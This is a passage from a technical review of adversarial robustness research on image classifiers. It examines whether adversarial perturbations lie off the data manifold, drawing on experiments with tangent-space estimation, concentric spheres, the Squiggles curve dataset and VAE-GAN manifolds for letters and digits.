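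*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) still uses local principal components. It takes the 500 nearest neighbours of each input and weights every direction by how much the neighbours vary along it, so it needs no sharp line between tangent and normal. But 500 points can vary in at most 499 directions around their average, so in a space with thousands of dimensions, the number of neighbours determines how many directions count as normal, whatever the true manifold looks like.

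The number of neighbours is hard to choose. Suppose the data lie on a unit circle with noise of about 0.01. Points within 0.1 of the input are at most 0.005 from the tangent line, but noise can tilt a line from the input to one of them by almost 6 degrees. At a distance of 0.5, the noise hardly matters, but the circle is 0.12 from the tangent line. Kohli, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization*, point out that the best number depends on the curvature and the noise level, which are normally unknown. Their method links neighbouring points into a graph and computes functions that vary as slowly as possible over the whole graph. These functions change mainly along the manifold, not across the thin layer of noise around it, so their gradients give tangent directions. On noisy data, this worked considerably better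 than local principal components.

*MaDeL* (2026) trains two encoders whose Jacobians point along the manifold and perpendicular to it, which avoids having to compute the tangent and normal spaces. The paper demonstrates this geometry on a two-dimensional spiral, which is much simpler than photographs.

### How wrong the split can be

A real image x rarely lies on the model's surface, so the tangent space is the one at its reconstruction x′, not at x itself. *Geometry and Generalization* (2021) notes this about autoencoders in general, and conjectures that x and x′ are close enough for it not to matter much. On a unit circle, a reconstruction that lands 0.1 too far along the curve turns the tangent line by 5.7 degrees. In practice, the gap between x and x′ can be much larger than the attack. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images and their reconstructions in the *Dimpled Manifold*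 paper was 7.88, while the attack budget was 0.5. Bordt and colleagues remove the gap by training and testing their classifier on reconstructions instead of the original images. The split is then accurate, but it describes a classifier trained without the fine detail that the autoencoder lost.

A longer code usually improves reconstructions, but it can make the split less accurate. If the true manifold has 128 dimensions and the decoder captures only 64 of them, a perturbation spread evenly over the true tangent space has a measured tangent share of 50% instead of 100%. If the decoder captures all 128 and adds 128 unnecessary ones, a random normal perturbation on CIFAR-10 has a measured tangent share of 4.3% instead of zero. With as many code coordinates as pixels, every perturbation counts as entirely tangent. Bordt and colleagues came close to this limit, because the VAEs with the best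 image quality had codes almost as large as the images.

Performance in an application can be a poor guide to choosing the code length. Yi and colleagues used tangent parts to guide adversarial training, and clean accuracy was 83.1% with 64 code coordinates and 83.5% with 128. They suggest that the longer code gives a more accurate tangent space, but the difference is about as large as the variation between their repeated runs, so it is weak evidence for either length.

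A nearly rank-deficient Jacobian can ruin the split even if the surface is right. VAEs often leave some code coordinates almost unused, and different coordinates may have nearly the same effect on the image. Suppose two columns of J are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.001, 0). They span the horizontal plane, but only their difference determines its second direction. An error of 0.001 in the last coordinate of the second column tilts the plane by 45 degrees and raises the tangent share of a vertical vector from zero to 50%. The formula with (JᵀJ)⁻¹ also amplifies rounding errors, because it squares the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, here from 2,000 to 4 million. Single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven digits.

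The usual remedy is to drop directions with very small singular values and recalculate the chance share with the smaller k. Another is to add a small number η to the diagonal of JᵀJ before inverting it. Kohli and colleagues do something similar to keep their gradient estimates from becoming very large. With η added, the tangent part keeps only a fraction s²/(s² + η) of δ's component along a direction with singular value s, so the tangent and normal parts are no longer exactly perpendicular and their squared lengths no longer add up to that of δ.

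Curvature causes a tangent step to leave the surface. On a unit circle, a tangent step of length t ends √(1 + t²) − 1 away from the curve, or about t²/2 when t is small. For t = 0.04, as in the worked example, that distance is 0.0008. For t = 0.5 it is 0.12, nearly a quarter of the step. On a circle of radius R the distance is about t²/(2R), so gently curved surfaces allow longer steps. Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work that found mostly low curvature in the surfaces of deep generative models, though this doesn't show that the real data manifold is equally flat.

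Most of these errors tilt the estimated tangent space away from the true one. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) measures the tilt by the sine of the largest principal angle, which is the largest angle between a direction in one space and the closest direction in the other. A purely normal vector can be wrongly assigned a tangent share of up to the square of this sine, which is 3% for a tilt of 10 degrees and 12% for 20 degrees. The chance share for CIFAR-10 with k = 128 is 4.2%, so a 10-degree tilt can produce most of a chance-level result from a perturbation with no tangent part.

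That worst case assumes that the perturbation points exactly where the plane has tilted. If all 128 directions tilt by 10 degrees, a random normal vector gains a false tangent share of only about 0.13%. But adversarial perturbations are not random, and they may well line up with fine detail that the decoder gets wrong. Comparing with chance can't reveal this error, because a random perturbation has an expected share of k/n in any k-dimensional space, tilted or not. The 2026 paper could measure the tilt because it used surfaces such as a torus, where the true tangent space is known, but the tilt can't be measured this way for photographs because their true tangent space is unknown.

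### Splitting an attack, restricting it, or attacking the code

Experimenters use the tangent space in three ways, and papers often describe the results of all of them as "on-manifold" or "off-manifold".

| Procedure | What the budget limits | Does the result lie on the model's surface? | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a finished perturbation | The whole perturbation, in input space | Not usually | Which way does an unrestricted attack go? |
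| Restrict every attack step to tangent or normal directions | The restricted perturbation, in input space | Only for tangent steps from a point on a flat surface | How far must an attack go in these directions to cause an error? |
| Attack the code | The change to the code | Yes | Can a nearby output of the model fool the classifier? |

Splitting a finished perturbation does not show whether a different tangent perturbation could fool the classifier. In the circle example, the tangent part has length 0.04 and the whole perturbation has length 0.13. If adding only the tangent part leaves the classifier's answer unchanged, the classifier has resisted a perturbation that is less than a third as long as the original and was not optimised to work alone. Scaling the tangent part up to 0.13 would make the lengths equal, but an attack designed for tangent directions might still find a more effective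 perturbation.

To restrict an attack, the *Dimpled Manifold* paper projects the gradient onto the tangent or normal space at every PGD step, then rescales it to the chosen step length. The ordinary attacks whose perturbations the paper splits had at most 50 steps and L2 budgets of 2 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The restricted attacks had up to 1,000 steps and budgets of 10 and 3, and the tangent attack took steps ten times as long. The larger budgets are reasonable for finding the distance to the nearest error, and the attacks did stop at the first error. But a success at a distance of 3 on CIFAR-10 is not evidence of vulnerability within 0.5. At such distances the flat tangent space may also be far from the curved manifold, and keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 can move the perturbation out of the chosen subspace.

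*Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, a longer version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues on in-manifold risk, avoids computing the whole tangent space. It uses an iterative method to find one promising tangent direction and searches along it as far as the budget allows. For the normal space, it generates many directions in turn, because a single random one would miss most of the possibilities. Either search can overlook a successful attack, so the measured error rates are lower bounds. On the paper's simplest artificial datasets, the in-manifold attack runs ordinary PGD and then moves the end point back to the manifold. This is closer to splitting a finished perturbation than to restricting the search to the manifold, and it probably underestimates how well an attacker could do with a restricted search.

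An attack on the code searches for a change η such that the classifier mislabels g(z + η). The result stays on the model's surface however large η is, so it avoids the t²/2 error of a tangent step. On the circle, a code change of 0.5 leads to (0.88, 0.48, 0), which is still on the circle, while a tangent step of the same length leaves it and ends at (1, 0.5, 0). But the attack starts from the reconstruction g(z), and if the classifier already mislabels g(z), η did not cause the mistake.

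Limiting the code change η does not limit the distance in pixel space either. For the same small code change, the decoder (cos 2z, sin 2z, 0) moves an image about twice as far as (cos z, sin z, 0), although both trace the same circle. For this reason, *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness* criticises attacks that limit only the code change. With several code coordinates, a ball of codes becomes an ellipsoid of images whose half-axes are proportional to the singular values of J. If these range from 0.1 to 10, the same limit allows a hundred times as much movement in one image direction as in another.

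The stretching also affects the attack's direction. Peng and colleagues derive that a gradient step in the code moves the image along JJᵀ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. A tangent-restricted PGD step moves it along P∇L. If the decoder stretches one direction ten times as much as another, the code attack weights that direction 100 times as heavily in each step. The two attacks can therefore find different errors on the same surface. A fair comparison requires at least measuring the pixel distance from the original image to each attacked one.

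## Spheres and drawn curves, where the manifold is known exactly

For photographs, the manifold has to be learned from the data, and an attack can look off-manifold because the learned version is wrong. Artificial data avoid this problem because the formula that generates them determines exactly which inputs lie on the manifold. The two best-known experiments on such data seem to disagree. Networks trained to tell two spheres apart made errors on the manifold close to almost every input, while a network trained on drawings of curves made few errors on the manifold.

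### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues, in the paper first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, used two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Each sphere is a class, and the classifier predicts which sphere a point is on from its coordinates. The correct label depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so moving a point along its sphere never changes its label.

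They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, using each point once. It made no errors on 20 million new points, which puts its error rate below about 1 in 7 million with 95% confidence. They then attacked it with up to 1,000 steps of PGD, moving each point back onto its sphere after every step. The attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart, and the other class is 0.3 away.

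The attack found such errors only in high dimensions. It found none in versions with 10 to 90 dimensions, though it could have missed some, and with 100 dimensions the average distance was still about 0.7.

A simpler network illustrates how a classifier can be almost perfect and still have errors close by. It squares the outputs of its hidden units and adds them up. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

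α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

and it classifies every point correctly if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. After training on 50 million points, they all did. After training on 1 million, most were out of range, yet the estimated error rate was no more than 1 in 100 billion. A random point spreads its squared length over all 500 coordinates, so coefficients that are too large and too small average out. An attacker on the inner sphere can undo the averaging by shifting squared length towards the coordinates with large coefficients.

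### Why a small error rate puts errors nearby

Gilmer and colleagues proved that, on the spheres, a classifier with any appreciable error rate must have errors near most points. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and d the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. Then d is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function.

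The proof starts with the arrangement of errors that keeps them as far as possible from the rest of the sphere. By a classical theorem, this is a cap, the piece of the sphere that a flat cut slices off. A single coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so a cap covering a share μ of the surface begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator. Most of the sphere lies close to the equator, so this height is also roughly the distance from a typical point to the cap.

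On a three-dimensional globe, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98, near the pole. In 500 dimensions, it begins at 0.10. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 1 in 10 million raises the maximum average distance only from 0.10 to 0.23, so even a very large improvement in accuracy can make a classifier only slightly more robust.

The first network's errors, at a distance of 0.18, were somewhat closer than the maximum the theorem allows. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three different designs. At the stages of training when errors were still frequent enough to count, the average distances were close to the maximum for that number of errors, even for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters.

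But the theorem assumes that a network makes errors and does not explain why it makes them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) says the result covers even an optimal classifier, which is too strong, since the simpler network made no errors on the spheres after training on 50 million points.

The sphere result also depends on the sphere's symmetry, which real data lack. Handwritten digits vary far more in some directions than in others. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region by cutting off 1% of the images along the direction of greatest variation. The average image was 6.59 away from this region in L2 distance, whereas an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore doesn't force errors to be this close, and training can push them farther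 away without reducing their number. An adversarially trained network had twice the error rate, but the attack had to move images an average of 5.0 to find an error.

Later theorems extend the argument to other distributions. For example, *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that if a class takes up enough of a sphere, almost all of its points are close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. But *The Role of Input Dimensionality* cites a result showing that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class occupies a small enough region. Data on a low-dimensional manifold may well meet that condition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

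### Circles with hundreds of normal directions

A sphere in 500 dimensions has 499 tangent directions and one normal direction at each point. The tangent share expected by chance is therefore 99.8%, so confining an attack to the sphere barely restricts it. Images, by contrast, have far more normal directions than tangent ones.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also object that the spheres are under-sampled. Even with 25 million training points on the inner sphere, the nearest one to a new point is typically about 1.2 away, not much less than the 1.4 between two random points. For a densely sampled case, they used two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3 and 1,000 training points on each, and then added up to 500 further coordinates in which every data point is zero. Networks became steadily less robust as the number of extra coordinates grew, although the circles stayed the same and were still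 densely sampled.

A plausible reason is that training cannot change the weights attached to a coordinate that is always zero, unless a separate penalty shrinks them. These weights keep their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. On this dataset, adding normal directions causes vulnerability, as the off-manifold hypothesis predicts.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between single-step gradient perturbations and the normal space. They gave no baseline, so the last column below shows one calculated for random directions.

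| Normal dimensions | Perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

With one normal dimension, the attack strongly prefers it. With 500, the perturbations are slightly *less* normal than random ones.

### Does a drawn curve cross itself?

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) wanted a task that had a known manifold and that people could judge by eye. Each picture in their Squiggles dataset shows one curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself.

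The code for a picture consists of 1,200 numbers: a horizontal amplitude, a vertical amplitude, a frequency and a phase for each of 300 sine waves. A program adds up the waves to get a point in the plane at each of 100 times t between −2 and 2. It centres these points and rescales them so that the longer side of the curve takes up 80% of the picture. Each of the 60 × 60 pixels gets a brightness of exp(−d²), where d is the distance in pixels to the nearest point of the curve. These steps are differentiable almost everywhere, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the code and use it to change the code in a way that increases the loss.

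The program finds the correct label by joining the 100 points with straight lines and checking whether any of the lines cross. This check has no useful gradient, but the program can repeat it after every attack. Researchers who attack photographs usually have to assume that a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, but Kindermans and Staats could test this.

The code has 1,200 numbers, but they affect the picture only through 100 points with two coordinates each, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a space of 3,600. The chance share is then at most 5.6%. The true values of both are probably much lower, because neighbouring points on a smooth curve move together.

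Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 network on about 66 million pictures without repeating any. It classified 98.75% of new pictures correctly. The task needs this much data, since the same network reached only 89.35% with about 33,000 pictures and 97.95% with 2 million. (Always answering "no crossing" would score 65%.)

### Attacking the code and attacking the pixels

The attack on the code used PGD with nine L2 limits, from 0.01875 to 4.8. The most damaging limit was 0.075, at which the network was still right 94.8% of the time. The attack on the pixels, with an L2 limit of 0.15, reduced accuracy to 12.86% through changes that are very hard to see. Kindermans and Staats then trained the network again with random noise on the pixels, and repeated the experiments at double the resolution.

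| Test | 60 × 60 pixels | 120 × 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75% | 99.59% |
| Strongest attack on the code | 94.8% | 98.62% |
| Pixel attack of 0.15, ordinary training | 12.86% | lower, no figure given |
| Pixel attack of 0.15, noise training | 92.84% | 96.50% |
| Pixel attack of 0.30, noise training | no figure given | 88.52% |

Doubling the resolution quadruples the number of pixels, so a perturbation with the same change per pixel is twice as long. The fair comparison is therefore between 92.84% and 88.52%, and by that measure the noise-trained network became slightly less robust.

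The change of resolution is itself a useful experiment because it adds more than 10,000 normal dimensions without changing the curves. On-manifold errors became rarer, while the ordinary network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. This pattern would be expected if normal directions cause the vulnerability, but the improvement on the manifold may have occurred because a sharper picture also makes crossings easier to see.

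Kindermans and Staats also checked whether the misclassified pictures were hard to classify. They estimated each picture's distance from the true boundary between the classes by changing its code until the correct label changed. They took the gradients for this search from another network, trained on a different family of curves, to make the estimate less likely to share the tested network's mistakes. About 6% of all pictures were within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 53% of the network's ordinary mistakes.

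Errors from the attack on the code were also closer to the boundary than typical pictures, though not as close as ordinary mistakes. Many of them look ambiguous to a person. The pixel attack made the ordinary network fail on pictures at any distance from the boundary, including curves with an obvious crossing. After noise training, the remaining errors were again mostly on hard pictures.

The 94.8% and 12.86% figures are hard to compare because the code change of 0.075 and the pixel change of 0.15 are in different units. Still, the attack on the code is unlikely to have been too small, because attacks with limits up to 64 times larger did less damage. A rough calculation from the dataset's formulas also suggests that even a random code change of 0.075 alters the pixels by around 0.5, several times the pixel limit, because shifting a thin line by a fraction of a pixel changes the brightness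 all along it.

The direction of the search is a more serious problem. PGD on the code pushes the network's output away from the original label, and the easiest way to do that may be to add or remove a crossing. That changes the correct label too, so the network should change its answer. Larger attacks changed the correct label more often, and also made some curves easier to classify. A search that rejected any step that changed the correct label could have found more errors, so the true accuracy under an on-manifold attack may be below 94.8%.

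### What training with noise tests

If errors occur because attacks leave the manifold, training on its surroundings should remove them. Kindermans and Staats trained with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 added to the pixels, which they describe as inflating the manifold like a balloon. The error rate under the pixel attack fell from 87% to 7%, and they conclude that the off-manifold hypothesis could explain 92% of the successful attacks.

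But noise of this strength over 3,600 pixels has a length of about 4.8, and the length hardly varies. If every training picture had this noise, the network was trained on practically nothing within 4 units of a clean curve, let alone within 0.15. Its good performance there must come from how it interpolates between noisy pictures.

Noise training also makes the classifier smoother in every direction. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, derive this for a network f with a squared-error loss. Small random perturbations raise and lower the loss equally to a first approximation, so only the second-order effect survives averaging. If the network already fits its training data, this effect amounts to adding a penalty

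(σ²/2) · Σ ‖∇f(x)‖²

to the loss, where σ is the noise's standard deviation and the sum runs over the training inputs. *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020) traces the equivalence back to a 1995 theorem by Christopher Bishop. The penalty applies to the whole gradient, so noise training flattens the network's output along the manifold as well as away from it.

The formula is only approximate for Squiggles, where the noise was not small and the network was trained with a classification loss. Noise training may also work differently in practice. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) attributes most of its benefit to a wider gap between the scores of the right and wrong classes, and less to smaller gradients. Either change would move the decision boundary away from an image regardless of the manifold.

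The noise-error explanation predicts much the same result and does not involve a manifold. Under the linear formula of Ford and colleagues, if a network mislabels fewer than 3% of the copies of a picture with noise of 0.08 added, it has no errors within 0.15 of that picture. Learning to classify noisy pictures would then be enough to stop the attack.

Jacobsen and colleagues also show how to distinguish between the possibilities. Purely tangent noise penalises only the tangent part of the gradient, and by the same argument purely normal noise would penalise only the normal part. Squiggles would suit this test well because the formulas give its tangent space exactly. The balloon interpretation would be much more convincing if normal noise worked as well as ordinary noise and tangent noise of the same strength per direction did little.

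Kindermans and Staats split the attacks on the noise-trained network into tangent and normal parts. The perturbations were concentrated on meaningful parts of the curve, but most of their power still came from the normal part. They give no exact share. A large normal part is unsurprising, because the tangent share expected by chance is at most 5.6%. But noise training removed most of the errors without making the remaining attacks mostly tangent, so a large normal part is a poor guide to how vulnerable a network is.

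Noise training helps much less on photographs. Ford and colleagues found only a moderate gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With noise of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, their network classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images, so it generalized poorly. Kindermans and Staats had over a thousand times as many training pictures, all correctly labeled, but they still do not expect noise training to keep working as the number of pixels grows.

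### Why the spheres and the curves disagree

Kindermans and Staats give two reasons for the different results. First, points on a 500-dimensional sphere are not pictures or sounds, so no change to them counts as too small for a person to notice. Second, the two spheres never touch, so no point on them is halfway between the classes. The classes in a set of synthetic letters with a known manifold don't touch either. A drawn curve, by contrast, can change gradually from not crossing itself to crossing itself, which makes some pictures objectively hard to classify.

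This explains why nobody can excuse an error on the spheres as a hard case, but not why there are errors near almost every point. The number of dimensions and the amount of data seem more important for that. The spheres have 499 dimensions and sparse training data, while the curves have at most 200 dimensions and probably far fewer that matter. Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors on spheres in fewer than 100 dimensions, so a low rate of on-manifold errors on Squiggles is roughly what one would expect.

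A third dataset supports this reading. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained networks to distinguish points drawn uniformly from two high-dimensional cubes. The cubes have the same dimension as the space around them, so there are no normal directions. With too little data, networks that were over 99% accurate still misclassified points inside the correct cube near every test point the researchers tried. With enough data, the networks could become robust, but this required almost 100 times as many points in 100 dimensions as in 20. In 500 dimensions, 10 million points were not enough.

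Madan and colleagues also rendered half a million images of three-dimensional objects, choosing the camera position and lighting from a known distribution. For 71% of the images that a ResNet18 classified correctly, they found a camera movement that caused an error. These movements averaged 1.83% of the camera's range, and the resulting images were still within the training distribution. But the network classified only 75% of ordinary images correctly, and a camera movement can change many pixels by a large amount. The errors are therefore more like ordinary test mistakes than like the errors caused by invisible perturbations in the pixel attack on Squiggles.

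The spheres are a clear counterexample to the claim that classifiers err because attacks leave the manifold, if that causal claim is meant to hold for all data. They are weak evidence about images, because they have only one normal direction and images have thousands. Squiggles supports the causal claim for one well-sampled dataset, mainly because the attack on the code failed so often and much less because noise training succeeded. The location claim, that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, holds for nearly all the pixel attacks on Squiggles, but random noise also lies off the manifold.

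## Letters, clothing and faces, where a VAE-GAN stands in for the manifold

No formula generates handwritten digits or photographs of faces, so testing attacks on them requires a substitute for the manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) began with synthetic letters whose manifold they knew, then moved to digits, clothing and faces, using a trained generative model as the substitute. They reported that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but that others exist on it. They also reported that robustness to on-manifold examples is essentially generalization, meaning accuracy on new data, and that robustness to ordinary attacks has little to do with generalization.

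### The letters, and a decoder for each class

The synthetic dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random, 112 times per typeface, which gives 1.12 million pictures of 28 × 28 pixels. The code that Stutz and colleagues published stores six numbers per picture for these transformations. The picture changes smoothly with the six numbers, so an attacker can compute gradients with respect to them. The letter and the typeface stay fixed, so the manifold consists of 10,000 separate six-dimensional surfaces in a space of 784 dimensions. The largest training set in the main experiments has 40,000 pictures, or about four per surface.

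The other datasets are the digits from EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST; Fashion-MNIST; and CelebA, photographs of celebrities that the classifier sorts into male and female. For these, a VAE-GAN stands in for the manifold. It is a VAE with a GAN's second network added, so the decoder is trained both to reconstruct the training images and to produce images that look real. On digits and letters, it produces sharp, mostly realistic pictures from a code of ten numbers.

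Their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example requires that the classifier get it wrong while the original label remains the most probable one under the true data distribution. Nobody can compute that probability for a handwritten digit, so they trained a separate VAE-GAN for every class. If one decoder drew all ten digits, a small change to the code of a 5 might turn it into a 6, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. A decoder trained only on 5s should draw only 5s, so they count everything it draws as a 5.

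### How far attacks land from the manifold

The ordinary attack was a version of PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1. It took up to 40 steps from each of five random starting points and stopped at the first misclassification.

Stutz and colleagues measured how far an attacked letter was from the FONTS manifold by searching over the possible values of the six transformation numbers for the closest picture of the same letter in the same typeface. The search almost always led back to the original picture, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. They concluded that attacks leave the manifold almost perpendicularly.

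For each EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST test image, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019) takes the 50 nearest neighbours and subtracts the image from each. The resulting difference vectors form the columns of a matrix X, and the perturbation δ is projected onto their span by finding the closest combination Xβ, just as with a decoder's Jacobian. The length of the remainder δ − Xβ is the distance to the approximate manifold, which was again about the length of the perturbation. The paper's supplementary material reports similar results after centring the neighbours on their own average. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which penalises the length of a perturbation instead of capping it, also left the manifold.

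But a random perturbation would do almost the same, as the chance share shows.

| | FONTS | EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the tangent space used | 6 | 50 |
| Chance share (of 784 dimensions) | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Distance ÷ length, random perturbation | 99.6% | 96.8% |
| Distance ÷ length, three times the chance share | 98.8% | 89.9% |

On FONTS, an attack that favoured tangent directions threefold would still end up at a distance from the manifold of almost 99% of the perturbation's length. Stutz and colleagues plotted histograms of distances, which can hardly show a difference that small. On EMNIST the difference is larger, but a random direction would still be "almost orthogonal" to the manifold. The random starting point weakens the evidence further, because an attack that stops at the first error may keep much of its starting noise. These measurements are therefore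 weak evidence that attacks move in normal directions more than chance would produce. A comparison with random perturbations of the same length would have been more informative.

At least the claim about where adversarial examples lie is safe. Some background pixels are black in every handwritten digit, so brightening one certainly moves the image off the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that attacks should be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. A well-trained network has a loss close to zero across the manifold. If the loss is constant along the manifold around an image, its gradient there has no tangent component, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold at a right angle.

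This works only if the loss is *exactly* constant. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the right class outscores the wrong one. If rotating a letter reduces the margin from 10 to 5, the loss rises from about 0.00005 to 0.007, which looks constant for most purposes. But the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the margin multiplied by a small negative number, so a low loss shortens the gradient without turning it away from the manifold, and attacks like PGD rescale the gradient anyway. A constant loss would also mean no errors on the manifold near the image, but Stutz and colleagues later found some.

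### Attacking the code

To find these on-manifold errors, they encoded a test image and searched for the change to its code that, once decoded, most increased the classifier's loss. Each number in the code could change by up to 0.3, which is less than a third of a standard deviation because codes roughly follow a standard normal distribution. On FONTS, they could search over the true transformation parameters instead.

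The attack found errors on all four datasets, though they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Successful changes tended to be meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Ordinary perturbations of the same images looked like noise.

But a small change to the code can be a large change in pixels. Stutz's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2022), shows a code change of 0.16 that altered a pixel by 0.99, almost from black to white and more than three times the ordinary pixel budget. The code attack can change individual pixels more, but it can move in only ten (or six) directions, so the success rates of the two attacks can't show whether networks are weaker off the manifold than on it.

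### Is on-manifold robustness the same as generalization?

Stutz and colleagues argue that an on-manifold adversarial example is a test error, since the data distribution could have produced it. If so, a network that makes fewer test errors should be harder to fool on the manifold. To check this, they trained small convolutional networks on 250 to 40,000 images, five for each training set size, and compared test error with the share of correctly classified images that each attack could make the network misclassify.

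On-manifold success did fall as test error fell, very clearly on FONTS and EMNIST and less clearly on Fashion-MNIST. The results, including those for several special kinds of training, cover roughly these ranges:

| Dataset | Test error | On-manifold attack success | Ordinary attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FONTS, true manifold | up to 60% | up to 100% | 50 to 100% |
| FONTS, learned manifold | up to 60% | up to 60% | 50 to 100% |
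| EMNIST, learned manifold | up to 8% | up to 8% | up to 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, learned manifold | 10 to 30% | up to 20% | 20 to 100% |

How much support the EMNIST row gives depends on the attack. With an L2 budget of 0.3 on the code change, PGD succeeded on at most about 3% of EMNIST images, so it found errors about as rarely as ordinary testing did. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no fixed budget, succeeded on roughly 50 to 60%, against networks with a test error of only a few per cent. So about half of the digits had an error on the learned surface, but not very close by. Under this attack, the success rate still rose with test error but was far higher.

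The number of dimensions probably matters too. Suppose codes follow a standard normal distribution with k coordinates, and the classifier misclassifies the 1% of codes beyond a flat boundary 2.33 units from the centre. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.3 can move a code up to 0.3 × √k towards the boundary. With k = 10, this limit is 0.95 units, enough to reach an error from about 8% of codes. With k = 100, it is 3 units, enough to reach an error from 75% of codes, although the test error is still 1%.

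This fits what Gilmer and colleagues found on their 500-dimensional spheres. Test error is an average over the manifold, while an attack looks for the worst case nearby, so in hundreds of dimensions a model can have a very low test error and still have errors close to most points. "Essentially generalization" fairly describes letters and digits with six to ten dimensions, where fewer errors mean fewer successful attacks within a small budget, but it doesn't hold in general.

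### More data, same ordinary vulnerability

Extra training data hardly affected ordinary attacks. On FONTS, their success rate stayed about level as test error fell, except against adversarially trained networks. The pattern was even clearer for fully connected networks, which the attack fooled almost 100% of the time whatever their test error.

A success rate near 100% is a coarse measure, since the distance to the nearest error could double without changing it. But Stutz reports that the average perturbation size on CelebA led to the same conclusion. The result also held for larger convolutional networks. When the attacker had to craft perturbations on a different network, success on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST could drop from 80% or more to 10% or less, so the transfer results are much noisier.

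The finding was partly a reply to researchers who thought that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. Tsipras and colleagues had proved this for an artificial dataset. In a two-dimensional version, the first coordinate matches the label (+1 or −1) 90% of the time, and the second is normally distributed around +3 or −3, depending on the label. Their attacker may shift the second coordinate by 6, which can move a point of class +1 from (−1, 3) to (−1, −3). The new point is in the middle of the other class, which is about 600 million times more likely to have produced it. Under Stutz and colleagues' definition, this is not an adversarial example, because the correct label has changed. They concede that other definitions would give different answers.

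They attribute the usual drop in accuracy from adversarial training to the network having to learn a large number of noise-like patterns off the manifold as well as its task. On FONTS, a network with adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary training, so more data could make up for the drop, at least on that dataset.

But robust accuracy can also change during ordinary training. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) tracked networks long after their training loss had almost reached zero. Test accuracy stayed at nearly 100% on MNIST and about 95% on Fashion-MNIST, while robust accuracy under PGD kept rising. With an optimiser that also estimates the curvature of the loss, robust accuracy reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST at the same budget of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues had measured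 3.5% on MNIST after ordinary training.

This agrees with Stutz and colleagues that accuracy and ordinary robustness can change independently, but it suggests that their 20 passes through the training data may have been too few to show what ordinary training can do. Very long training also shrinks the loss gradient towards zero, and PGD can then miss nearby errors because it has no usable gradient to follow. The same work found about 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without any adversarial training, whereas RobustBench lists 0.0% for an undefended network, so a stronger attack might well lower these numbers.

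### Training on on-manifold adversarial examples

If on-manifold errors are test errors, training on them should improve accuracy. Stutz and colleagues therefore adapted adversarial training to use on-manifold examples. For each training image, they searched for the change to its code that most increased the loss, decoded the changed code, and trained the network on the resulting image with the original label.

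With the true transformations, this substantially reduced test error on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. Using a learned VAE-GAN instead kept most of the benefit. The gain was smaller but still clear on EMNIST, and smaller again on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the VAE-GANs were worse.

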